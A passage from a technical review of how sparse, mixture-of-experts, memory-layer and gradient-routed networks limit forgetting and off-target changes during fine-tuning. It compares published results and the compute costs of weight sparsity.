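If the router can change during training, learning one task can erase another, even when the two tasks began in separate experts. Suppose each expert has one weight, and the ideal weight is 1 for the first task and −1 for the second. A single expert that learns the first task and then the second ends at −1, with an error of $(-1-1)^2 = 4$ on the first. Two experts with fixed routing can hold 1 and −1 and make no errors. But if the router later sends the first task to the second expert, training moves that expert's weight from −1 to 1, and the error on the second task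 rises from 0 to 4.

The theory leaves out most of what makes real models hard to separate. It has no attention, residual stream or shared experts, and its router assigns whole tasks to experts, whereas a transformer's router assigns single tokens. Even in this easier setting, adding experts doesn't necessarily improve the result.

### Gradient overlap in weight-sparse networks

A weight-sparse network has no router that could change, but its neurons can still serve several features. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) directly measured how much updates overlap in sparse and dense networks. They used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards by trial and error, to train networks to control simulated bodies, such as a walking humanoid and a running dog.

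Before training, they deleted a random share of the weights, between 10% and 90%, and kept those positions at zero throughout. The default network had about 4.5 million parameters and the large one about 109 million. They then sampled data points and computed the cosine between the loss gradients $g_i$ and $g_j$ of each pair:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert}$$

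A step on point $i$ changes the loss on point $j$ in proportion to $g_i \cdot g_j$. The off-target ratio for the loss is therefore $C_{ij}\, \lVert g_j \rVert / \lVert g_i \rVert$. With a cosine $C_{ij}$ of 0.2 and gradients of equal length, reducing the loss on $i$ by 1 reduces the loss on $j$ by 0.2. If the cosine is negative, reducing the loss on one point increases it on the other.

The large sparse and dense networks started with similar cosines, but after training the sparse network's cosines were much closer to zero. Ma and colleagues show this in heat maps, without a summary number. The result agrees well with the earlier algebra for weight masks, in which a random mask leaves the average ratio about the same and any benefit has to come from how the network arranges its features during training.

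However, the dense network's gradients may have overlapped more because it trained badly. During training, many of its neurons became nearly inactive and its gradients shrank. It also represented its inputs with fewer independent directions than the sparse network. A network that represents different inputs in nearly the same way will also have similar gradients for them. Sparsity may therefore have reduced gradient overlap by preventing a failure that is common in large reinforcement learning networks, rather than by separating features that a healthy dense network would mix.

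That makes it risky to apply the result to language models, which don't usually fail in this way as they grow. The compared data points also came from the same control task, where some overlap between updates is useful. Ma and colleagues measured gradients during training from scratch. They didn't fine-tune the finished networks on a new task to see what the networks had lost.

Sheng and Fu come closer to that test with the dense and weight-sparse transformers they trained on short logical proofs. After supervised training on 5 billion tokens, they continued with reinforcement learning on proofs that combine several rules. This second stage included no single-rule proofs, so any change in accuracy on those proofs would be an off-target effect.

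The second stage raised overall accuracy at every level of sparsity. With the simplest training data, accuracy rose from 59% to 94% in the dense model and from 74% to 98% in the model with 90% zeros. Sheng and Fu don't report single-rule accuracy by sparsity, but their averages over all levels suggest that it rose from about 76% to 80% in one setting and from about 73% to 76% in another for models trained on more varied proof formats. The off-target change was therefore probably small and beneficial, as might be expected when combined proofs use the same rules.

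With the simplest data, the models can't have forgotten much, so there was little forgetting to compare. All the models ended with at least 93% accuracy over nine equally weighted tasks, four of which were single-rule. Even if every combined proof was correct, average single-rule accuracy must have been at least 85%. A useful test would need a second stage that conflicts with the first, or at least makes the dense model noticeably worse at something.

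None of these studies fine-tunes a weight-sparse language model and a matched dense one on the same narrow data and compares what else changes. The evidence for weight-sparse language models concerns their circuits and individual weights, and does not show whether fine-tuning changes their behaviour less outside the target task. A test of this would have to specify whether fine-tuning is allowed to make zero weights nonzero, because the new connections could restore the feature sharing that sparse training had removed.

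## Updates restricted to chosen experts, memory slots or weights

A developer can also restrict which parts of a modular network can change during training. After pretraining, the developer can look for parts that matter for the new data and little else, and update only those. Another option is to reserve weights for a topic and send that topic's updates to them while the network first learns it.

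### Sparse memory fine-tuning

The clearest test of a selection rule comes from Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They used a language model with 1.3 billion parameters and 22 layers, and replaced the feed-forward part of layer 12 with a memory layer. This holds one million slots, each with two learned vectors called a key and a value. For each token, the layer does the following:

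1. It multiplies the token's vector by a learned matrix to get a query.
2. It finds the 32 keys that have the largest inner products with the query.
3. A softmax turns those inner products into weights $s_i$ that sum to 1.
4. It adds up the matching values, $y = \sum_i s_i v_i$, and a gating step scales the result before it enters the residual stream.

Four of these lookups run in parallel, so a token reads at most 128 of the million slots. A slot is like a tiny expert that always gives the same output, and the keys act as the router.

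The selection rule then limits training to a few of the slots that a batch reads. It borrows TF-IDF, a score from document search that ranks a word highly if it is frequent in one document and rare in others. Lin and colleagues first recorded which slots the model read on 1,000 batches of general web text. During fine-tuning, they scored each slot $i$ as

$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \times \log \frac{1001}{n_i + 1}$$

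where $c(i)$ is the number of times the current batch reads the slot and $n_i$ is the number of background batches that read it. Training updates the values of the slots with the highest scores and leaves everything else frozen, including the keys. The next batch gets a new selection.

Suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads. One slot accounts for 100 of them but also appears in 999 background batches, so it scores about 0.00001. Another accounts for only 20 reads and appears in only 9 background batches, so it scores about 0.009. The rule ranks the second slot far higher because the first probably does something general, such as helping with grammar.

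The earlier formula for separate experts shows why this should help. If training on input $A$ updates only the slots in a set $T$, the off-target ratio for the memory's output on input $B$, before the gating step, is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} s_i(A)\, s_i(B)}{\sum_{i \in T} s_i(A)^2}$$

Suppose $A$ reads four slots with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and $B$ shares only the first, which it also reads with weight 0.4. Updating all four slots gives a ratio of $0.16/0.30 \approx 0.53$. Updating only the other three reduces the ratio to zero, but each step then changes the output on $A$ by about half as much.

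This design also prevents router drift, which can undo the separation between experts. Everything that determines which slots the model reads for a given text is frozen, so the model reads the same slots for that text before and after training.

### Forgetting compared with LoRA and full fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, one at a time. Each training step used 64 paraphrases of one fact and updated 500 memory slots. To measure forgetting, they tested the model on NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions, and computed an F1 score from the words its answers shared with the correct ones.

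The score on NaturalQuestions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned the new facts at least as well with sparse memory fine-tuning as with the other two methods.

In a second task, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages, again one at a time but with 10,000 slots updated per step. LoRA and full fine-tuning did better here than with single facts, probably because the rewritten passages were more varied. They matched sparse memory fine-tuning on the new material but still forgot much more.

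The optimizer explains some of the gap. Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent for sparse memory fine-tuning and AdamW for the other two methods, because each method performed best with that optimizer. When they tried gradient descent with LoRA, one run reached an F1 of 0.58 on the new facts and 0.09 on NaturalQuestions. Runs that barely changed the model scored about 0.14 on NaturalQuestions, so LoRA lost roughly a third of its score instead of 71%. But it also learned less than sparse memory fine-tuning, which scored above 0.7 on the new facts. When every method used AdamW, sparse memory fine-tuning still caused the least forgetting. But the starting score of about 0.14 is low, so large percentage drops correspond to small absolute ones.

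### What the selection rule adds

The memory layer did not by itself prevent catastrophic forgetting. When Lin and colleagues fully fine-tuned the same memory model, its loss on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose to 3.87. With sparse memory fine-tuning, the loss stayed below 1.5.

In other tests, training was still confined to the memory, but slots were chosen without TF-IDF's comparison with background text. Updating every slot that a batch read, or the 500 it read most often, taught the model the facts about as well as updating the 500 selected by TF-IDF, but caused more forgetting. With a limit of 50 slots, choosing by raw frequency fell further behind TF-IDF, both in learning the new facts and in preserving old abilities.

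The gradient argument predicts this. Each token reads a tiny share of the memory, but different texts still read some of the same slots, and a new batch is likely to use those shared slots heavily. Because reading is sparse, the developer can change some slots safely, and the rule identifies which ones.

The rule also needs a suitable background sample of the knowledge to protect. Forgetting increased significantly when TriviaQA itself was the background, while NaturalQuestions worked about as well as general web text. A topic missing from the background would be poorly protected, because the rule would allow its slots to change.

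Updating a fact can require changing far fewer slots than the model reads for it. Lin and colleagues looked for slots that the model read both on every paraphrase of a fact and on the matching question, and typically found 100 to 500. For a question about a swimmer's ban there were 477, but updating 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly.

### Adding memory to an existing model

Lin and colleagues used a model pretrained with a memory layer. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory to a dense model that was already trained, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They inserted 16,384 slots at each of three layers, either replacing the feed-forward part or adding the memory's output to that part's output. They first trained the new memory on 50,000 chat responses so that it would work with the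 rest of the model. Then they fine-tuned on 60,000 four-option medical exam questions from MedMCQA, updating 512 slots per layer at each step.

Gupta and colleagues compared TF-IDF with a rule for choosing slots that scores each one by $p \log(p/q)$, where $p$ is the slot's share of reads in the current batch and $q$ is its share in background text. This score is the slot's contribution to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. They also tried versions in which training could adjust how strongly each memory layer contributed.

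To measure forgetting, they used TriviaQA accuracy and perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Method | Medical exam | TriviaQA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 34.4% | 25.6% | 13.1 |
| memory added, TF-IDF | 34.6% | 25.5% | 12.8 |
| memory added, KL | 36.9% | 25.2% | 12.7 |
| memory added, adjustable strength, TF-IDF | 36.9% | 24.5% | 13.5 |
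| memory added, adjustable strength, KL | 37.8% | 22.3% | 13.1 |
| memory as replacement, KL | 35.4% | 17.9% | 16.6 |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 19.3% | 15.5 |
| full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 16.3% | 18.9 |

The added memory with the KL rule gained 2.5 points on the medical exam and lost 0.4 points on TriviaQA, while perplexity improved slightly. LoRA gained 4.6 points on the exam but lost 6.3 on TriviaQA, and full fine-tuning gained 5.4 but lost 9.3.

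Replacing the original feed-forward parts did much more damage. Most of the damage probably came from discarding trained weights, which the later sparse updates could not restore.

### Less forgetting or less learning

Low forgetting is only impressive relative to how much a method learned, because a method that leaves the model unchanged forgets nothing. The added memory with TF-IDF lost only 0.1 points on TriviaQA, but it also gained only 0.2 points on the exam.

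A rough way to adjust for how much each method learned is to divide the points lost on TriviaQA by the points gained on the exam. This gives about 0.2 for the added memory with the KL rule, 1.4 for LoRA and 1.7 for full fine-tuning, so the memory's advantage doesn't seem to come only from learning less. But the ratio may rise quickly as the model learns more. With adjustable strength, the KL version gained another 0.9 points on the exam and lost another 2.9 on TriviaQA, which raises its ratio to about 1. Results for both versions varied by well over a point between training runs, so the exact ratios are unreliable.

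A fairer comparison would stop LoRA once it had gained 2.5 points and measure its forgetting then, but Gupta and colleagues report only final results. The stopping point could matter a great deal because off-target change can come late in training, as most of the emergent misalignment did in one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs.

Lin and colleagues made a more complete comparison by varying the learning rate, the number of trainable slots and the size of the LoRA corrections. Across these settings, sparse memory fine-tuning learned more facts and lost less performance on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. In their model, the smaller loss therefore wasn't due to learning fewer facts.

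In the Qwen experiment, Gupta and colleagues measured drift from the original model, so their figures combine the effects of medical training with those of the earlier training on chat responses. They acknowledge that they did not separate the two. The chat training may have improved perplexity and hidden some of the damage from the medical training.

Their updates were also less sparse than Lin and colleagues', changing about 3% of the slots in a layer at each step, compared with 0.05% in the fact-learning experiment. Over roughly 11,000 steps, these updates could have changed a large part of the memory. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the KL rule may keep selecting the same heavily used slots, which could explain why it sometimes damaged factual knowledge more than TF-IDF did.

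*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same four researchers, also found less forgetting with sparse memory than with full fine-tuning. TF-IDF preserved performance on NaturalQuestions better when the model learned from TriviaQA, while the KL rule was more stable when it learned from SimpleQA, another set of factual questions. Full fine-tuning learned less than sparse memory and still reduced performance on GSM8K. This is evidence against the idea that sparse memory forgets less only because it learns less, but full fine-tuning may have learned so little because its settings were poor. The study has no LoRA comparison and describes its training data inconsistently, so it adds little to the later one.

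### Selecting experts in a finished model

In a mixture of experts (MoE), the same approach can update whole experts instead of memory slots. *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (2024) proposed expert-specialized fine-tuning, which trains only the experts most relevant to a task. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) write in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the method builds on the observation that an MoE sends most of a task's tokens to a few experts. They object that experts in ordinary MoEs don't separate reliably by domain.

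Choosing experts by how much the new data uses them is like choosing memory slots by raw frequency, which caused more forgetting than choosing them by TF-IDF. Experts are also much larger than slots and often hold unrelated topics, so even a good choice of experts would restrict updates less precisely.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues tested how well experts separate by domain, though they removed experts instead of training them selectively. They kept only the experts that an MoE used most for a subject, such as mathematics or biology. In an ordinary MoE, keeping a quarter of the experts reduced accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and keeping an eighth reduced it by about 15. The ordinary model's experts tended to specialize in features such as prepositions and punctuation, which are needed for every subject.

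Their own model, EMO, lost only about 1 and 3 points in the same tests. It has the same design as the ordinary model, but its training restricts routing. For each document, the router averages its probabilities over all the tokens and selects a pool of experts, for example 32 of 128. It must then choose each token's 8 experts from that pool. A document is usually about one subject, so experts that serve the same subject end up in the same pools without anyone labeling the data.

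Wang and colleagues balanced the load over a large and varied set of documents, so that load balancing would not spread each document's tokens over many experts. They also varied the pool size at random, because a model trained with one size worked poorly with others.

EMO seems a better starting point for expert-specialized fine-tuning than an ordinary MoE. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned some of the reduced models, but they measured accuracy only on the chosen subject, not the effect on other subjects. EMO's experts also share one attention system and one expert that runs on every token, and a developer would have to freeze both to restrict updates to the chosen experts.

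### Gradient routing

A developer can decide in advance where a model will learn a topic, instead of searching the finished model for the right parts to update. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this with a mask that, on data about the chosen topic, stops gradients from reaching neurons outside a reserved region. The network still processes every input normally.

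For the single linear layer from earlier, let $m$ be a list with a 1 for each reserved neuron and a 0 for the others. A training step on $A$ becomes

$$\Delta W = -\eta\,(m \odot e)\,A^\top$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The output on $B$ changes by $-\eta\,(m \odot e)(A \cdot B)$. Neurons outside the region don't change at all, but inside it the off-target ratio is still $A \cdot B / A \cdot A$. Gradient routing therefore doesn't reduce overlap between inputs by itself. It determines which neurons the update affects, so the developer can later delete them.

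Restricting the updates for one word can also affect how a model represents related words. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter transformer and masked gradients wherever the next word was "California". In the middle layers, only the first dimension of the residual stream received gradients at those points. After training, the output vectors for "California" aligned most closely with that dimension. Those for "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also ranked near the top, although the researchers had not applied the masks to those words.

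Once the region reserved for a topic contains features that are useful for related data, the model uses them for that data too, an effect called absorption. This reduces the error on that data, so training is less likely to build the same features elsewhere. Absorption helps when labels are incomplete, but the region may also take in neighbouring topics that the developer wanted to keep separate.

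### Deleting the reserved weights

If a model stores a topic only in the reserved region, deleting that region should remove the topic and leave other abilities intact. Deleting the region and checking what else the model loses tests separation in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

Cloud and colleagues tested gradient routing on virology in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. They routed the updates from 20 words, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on general educational web text, so they evidently supported far more than virology.

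The damage became selective only after the researchers fine-tuned the model on general text for 32 steps. They then gave it two virology documents to see how quickly it could relearn. The loss remained 0.18 above its original value on virology, compared with 0.03 on general text. The virology figure was nearly the same when they left out the 20 routed words, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. This shows that gradient routing can localize knowledge, but the large initial damage shows that it didn't isolate that knowledge.

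Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a few neurons and one attention head in every layer, then treat three kinds of training data differently:

| Data | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| labeled as the chosen topic | active and updated | active but not updated |
| labeled as something else | switched off | active and updated |
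| unlabeled | active and updated | active and updated |

Switching off the reserved weights for some of the general data trains the rest of the network to work without them. The masks block updates to individual weights, whereas the earlier method blocked signals passing through neurons and still let some of the topic's updates reach weights outside the region.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. They also trained two ordinary models on filtered data, one without biology articles and one without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. With the reserved weights deleted, their model predicted biology text worse than both filtered models. Its loss on the three neighbouring subjects was between those of the two filtered models, so it kept some of the knowledge that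 the stricter filter removed. On general subjects, its loss was slightly higher than that of a model trained normally on everything.

Removing only the biology articles also raised an ordinary model's loss on neighbouring subjects. Training on biology evidently helps a model with medicine and chemistry, and complete separation would lose that benefit.

### When some data has no label

Large training sets are never perfectly labeled, so some text on the chosen topic will update the whole network. Shilov and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by training small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of isolating Spanish. In one run, they left out the labels for a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens.

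Leakage, the paper's term for the ratio of these two numbers, is about 0.007 here, compared with 1 for a filter that misses the same text. In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabeled. Smaller models had higher leakage.

Gradients measured without masks support the absorption explanation. Relative to the size of the weights, Spanish text produced larger gradients in the reserved weights than in the rest of the network. But in the other weights, Spanish and English text produced gradients of fairly similar size. Shilov and colleagues think the gradients' directions may matter more than their sizes. Low leakage shows that little usable knowledge of Spanish remained outside the reserved weights, but Spanish text may still have changed the weights there in other ways.

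Biology knowledge also seemed to be missing from the Wikipedia model, not just suppressed. When fine-tuned on a mixture that included biology, it needed about 92 million biology tokens to match the normally trained model. A model that had learned biology normally and then gone through a standard unlearning method needed 13 million.

### Separate modules and frozen adapters

Roland and colleagues extended gradient routing to several topics at once. Their design, GRAM, gives each layer a large core block that always runs and a small module for each topic. The developer, rather than a learned router, chooses which modules are on. When the model trains on virology, for example, every batch updates the virology module, and about half of the batches also update the core.

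The experiments covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in models with 800 million parameters. Switching off a topic's module removed the model's knowledge of that topic about as well as leaving the topic out of the training data, and had little effect on the model's performance on general text.

LoRA adapters did about equally well when every document had a label. Roland and colleagues trained an ordinary model on general data, froze it, and then trained one adapter per topic with general data mixed in. An adapter changes the model's calculations for every input while it is on, but switching it off restores the original model exactly. Most of the isolation in this experiment therefore didn't require a modular architecture.

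With all four modules on, GRAM predicted virology text as well as with the virology module alone, but with all four LoRA adapters on, performance on virology and general text dropped. Each adapter was trained to correct the frozen model on its own, and the combined corrections interfered. GRAM was never trained with all its modules on either, but its core was sometimes trained on general data with a random module active, which may have made it less sensitive to active modules. Roland and colleagues say they don't have a clear explanation.

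GRAM also handled missing labels better than LoRA and filtering did. A model's score on a topic is the share of ordinary training that would reach the same loss, so a topic the model has not learned scores low. When half of the training data had no label, topics that were supposed to be absent scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both LoRA and filtering. With LoRA and filtering, unlabeled virology text had gone into the core as general data.

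Shilov and colleagues also mention *Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) among the modular designs that inspired knowledge localization. *Monet* is a mixture of experts in which each expert is meant to be monosemantic, or have a single meaning. If the experts are monosemantic, a developer can wait until after training to look for the ones that serve a domain, instead of reserving weights for it beforehand. Deleting those experts and testing the model on other domains would show whether it stores the domains separately, but not whether fine-tuning can change one domain without changing the others.

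### Experts trained apart

Separating the training runs themselves gives the strongest guarantee about which weights a dataset can change. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed a model in which organizations can each train an expert on private data and combine the results:

1. Everyone starts with the same dense model, trained on public text.
2. For each private dataset, the owner builds a small MoE with two experts, both copies of the public model's feed-forward part.
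3. One copy and all the attention weights stay frozen. Only the other copy and its part of the router learn from the private data.
4. The developers put the new experts into one model alongside the public expert.

Each dataset can affect only its own expert and the matching part of the router, so removing both removes the data's influence. The router also penalizes choosing a private expert over the public one, because the private experts never competed with one another during training.

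Shi and colleagues trained experts for seven kinds of data. For comparison, they trained the whole dense model separately on each kind. The scores below are averages over tests in each area:

| Model | Common-sense and science questions | MMLU | Mathematics | Code | News writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| public model | 68.7 | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| dense, trained on mathematics | 62.5 | 50.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 |
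| dense, trained on code | 40.5 | 29.5 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 |
| dense, trained on news | 46.5 | 36.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 70.8 | 60.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 |

The dense models lost much of their general ability, while FlexOlmo kept it and gained most of the specialist skills. Removing the news expert made news writing worse but had little effect on the other tests.

This is good evidence that the whole system limits off-target change, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of separating features. FlexOlmo keeps an untouched copy of the public expert and uses about 20 billion parameters per token, compared with 7 billion for each dense model. It might avoid forgetting mostly because it can still use the old weights.

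Separate experts were also not enough. A smaller version with four experts averaged 46.7 when each expert was trained beside the frozen public model, and 38.8 without this coordination. Experts trained alone can drift so far from the original model that their outputs no longer combine well. After some extra router training, the combined four-expert model scored 47.8, compared with 46.3 for an ordinary MoE trained jointly with the same compute.

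### Why freezing worked less well for behaviour

FlexOlmo's experts were trained on further pretraining text. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to post-training, which teaches a model how to respond to users. Freezing the shared weights prevented the experts from learning some skills. An expert for using software tools scored 20.3 when the token embeddings and output layer were frozen and 46.4 when they could change. Reinforcement learning on mathematics made no progress until the researchers unfroze more of the shared weights, especially attention.

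They therefore unfroze shared weights in stages and averaged the different versions of these weights when they combined the experts. This method no longer guarantees that each dataset changes only its own expert.

Keeping a frozen copy of the original feed-forward weights did not prevent forgetting either. The table shows the mathematics expert, which trained beside such a copy, after supervised fine-tuning on two kinds of data:

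| Fine-tuning data | Mathematics | Chat | Knowledge | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (original model) | 23.6 | 48.9 | 28.5 | 51.3 |
| mathematics only | 33.6 | 15.7 | 22.1 | 43.2 |
| mathematics and general data | 41.9 | 40.9 | 28.8 | 72.7 |

When the training data was only mathematics, chat ability collapsed, even though the model still contained the original expert. Mixing in general data recovered most of it. Much of the protection therefore came from the data rather than the architecture. Even so, the final model with all its experts scored only 38.7 on chat, about ten points below the original model.

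Replacing one expert in the combined model had mostly local effects. A better code expert raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed the average in every other area by less than 2. Upgrading the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13 points and changed no other area by more than about 1. These swaps also required retraining the router. Morrison and colleagues show that a developer can update one expert with few side effects, provided that the model has already learned to combine experts and the new expert is also trained on general data.

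They suggest that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which feed-forward weights can hold, whereas post-training changes broader behaviour, which requires changing the attention weights too. Behaviour can sometimes be localized. In a toy experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to reach two kinds of square on a small grid. They routed gradients to a separate expert for each kind, which later let them make the agent seek only one. But a language model uses the same behaviour in far more situations than the grid contains.

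This distinction matters for emergent misalignment, where a few attention heads had a large effect in the models Haseeb and Tahir studied. A rule that confines new facts to a few memory slots may not confine a change in how the model treats its users, or may do so only by preventing the model from learning the requested behaviour. Testing this would require fine-tuning on data such as insecure code under one of these rules, which none of these studies did.

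## The cost in compute and capability

A mixture of experts (MoE) can match a dense model with several times less compute. By contrast, Gao and colleagues report that weight-sparse transformers need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run.

### Why scattered zeros save so little

Current chips can't easily skip multiplications by zero, so a network with one nonzero weight in a thousand uses much more compute than its nonzero weights require. A graphics processor does most of its arithmetic in tensor cores, which load and multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. At this density, a block of 128 by 256 weights still contains about 33 scattered nonzero weights, so the chip has to process the full block.

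The chip also has general-purpose units that can handle weights one at a time. On Nvidia's H100, these perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the tensor cores. Based on these speeds alone, the general-purpose units would be faster than the tensor cores once fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero, but Gao and colleagues found that the real threshold was below 1%. Tensor cores also have a mode for matrices in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but it can at most double the speed, even if many more weights are zero.

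Gao and colleagues don't expect new hardware to close the gap. A chip for scattered weights needs wiring to route each weight separately, and that wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic.

Training is harder to speed up than running the finished model. For each weight matrix, a training step computes three large products: the layer's outputs, the error signals for the previous layer, and the gradient of every weight. The first two use the weights, so they could skip the zeros. The third multiplies activations by error signals, so zeros in the weights don't reduce the work. Even if the first two products took no computation, the step would still need a third of the original arithmetic.

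The training method needs the full gradient so that weights set to zero can become nonzero again. Adam also stores two running averages for every weight, including the zeros, and training got worse when Gao and colleagues kept only the most important averages. Starting from a dense network adds more compute. If the density falls steadily over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run, so even perfect sparse software would do a quarter of the dense work. A much faster reduction gave similar final losses in some experiments, so this extra compute may be avoidable. Many neurons also stop activating during training, but the chip still processes their weights.

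Widening the network improves both its predictions and its circuits, because the same number of connections can be placed in more positions. But doubling the width quadruples the size of most weight matrices, and the compute grows with it while the chip still processes the zeros. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger, so it doesn't replace widening.

Even reaching the limit that Barez and colleagues describe, tens of millions of nonzero weights, takes a lot of compute. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, a model with ten million nonzero weights needs matrices with ten billion positions. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post by a member of the project, calls this a "terrible cost" that the researchers accept because the circuits are so clean.

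### Faster sparse training in 2026

A network can be sparse from the first training step without using gradients for the weights set to zero. In *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) remove some of the least important weights every 100 steps and add the same number at random positions. They save memory by storing gradients and Adam's averages only for the weights in use.

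Earlier versions of this approach had sudden jumps in the loss. Xiao and colleagues traced these to Adam, which has no gradient history for a new weight. With the usual settings, its first step is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001} \approx 3.2$ times the learning rate, while an established weight typically moves by less than the learning rate. They suppressed the jumps by restarting Adam's step count for each new weight and raising its learning rate gradually over ten steps. The same problem could arise when a developer fine-tunes a weight-sparse model and allows new connections to form, and the oversized steps might themselves cause off-target changes.

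Xiao and colleagues' one-billion-parameter sparse model, which kept only 10% of its weights, reached a perplexity of 15.61 on web text, compared with 15.56 for a dense model. The gap was larger in smaller models. A model with 10% of its weights is about 100 times as dense as the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues measured prediction and memory, but not feature sharing, and they say that faster training still depends on better hardware and software. Removing weights in blocks of 32 suits chips better and raised perplexity by only about one point, but it further restricts which features each neuron can take as input.

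In *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond*, Madhyastha, Haziza and colleagues (2026) sped up training by 1.4 to 1.7 times, using the tensor cores' 2:4 sparsity mode for feed-forward weights and a related pattern for activations. However, this mode leaves up to half of the weights nonzero, and the training ends with an ordinary dense phase, which may fill in the zeros again.

Activation sparsity now takes much less compute than it used to. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, added a small $L_1$ penalty on activations and wrote software that skips inactive neurons. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 5,632 neurons per layer, the penalty reduced the average number of active neurons from 911 to fewer than 30. Average accuracy on seven tests barely changed, at 46.2% compared with 46.4%. A sparse two-billion-parameter model ran 20.5% faster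 and trained 21.9% faster than its dense counterpart.

The speedup is modest given the number of zeros, partly because these layers are gated. The chip must compute one of the three matrix products in full to determine which neurons are active before it can skip work in the other two. Attention takes as much compute as before.

Even a small speedup is much better than a hundredfold increase in compute. If two inputs activated random sets of equally strong neurons, reducing the number of active neurons from 911 to 30 would lower the off-target ratio in the outgoing matrix from 0.16 to 0.005. Real inputs don't activate random neurons, and Cetin and colleagues did not test whether unrelated features used different ones. But a developer could now run that test without using much compute to train the model.

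### The price of fewer active neurons

A stricter limit on active neurons makes predictions worse unless the layer gets wider. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula for this trade-off to their 35 small models:

$$\text{loss} = c\, M^{-0.038}\, K^{-0.015}, \qquad c \approx 1.696$$

Here $M$ is the number of neurons in a layer divided by the width of the residual stream, and $K$ is the number of neurons that can be active. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by $8^{0.015} \approx 1.03$. To cancel this 3% increase, the width has to grow by a factor $w$ such that $w^{0.038} = 8^{0.015}$, which gives

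$$w = 8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

The layer therefore needs about 2.3 times as many neurons to make up for having an eighth as many active. This estimate is rough. For the main sparse model, with $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, the formula predicts a loss of 1.44, but the measured loss was 1.466. This 1.7% error is more than half the size of the effect in the example.

The factor of 2.3 also uses an already sparse model as its baseline. The main sparse model is eight times as wide as the dense model with the same loss. It has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the eight largest, but it could then skip nearly all of the outgoing matrix, so its feed-forward layers would need about four times as much arithmetic as the dense model's.

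The width also cannot grow indefinitely. At $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, 3.5% of the neurons were dead, even though the training program regularly reset inactive ones. At $M = 64$, 22.9% were dead, so doubling the width added only about 60% more working neurons. The exponents could be quite different for a large model trained on general text.

### Mixtures of experts save compute

Developers adopt MoEs because they need less compute to reach the same quality. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures the saving as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute an MoE needs. Across more than 300 training runs, this ratio rose as the share of active experts fell and as training compute increased.

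They used the trend to predict a ratio above 7 for an MoE that runs 3.1% of its experts, then trained one to test the prediction. The MoE used 0.85 billion parameters per token, and the dense comparison model used 6.1 billion. After each had trained on a trillion tokens, the MoE had a slightly lower loss and had used less than a seventh of the compute.

But it had to store 17.5 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the dense model. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, studied when storing more parameters stops being worthwhile. When they counted only arithmetic, sparser models were always better, up to the sparsest in their data, which left 98.5% of parameters inactive per token. But real chips also have to hold the experts in memory and send tokens between them. For four server nodes running for five days, a less sparse model was best, with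 a predicted loss 0.031 lower than the sparsest option's.

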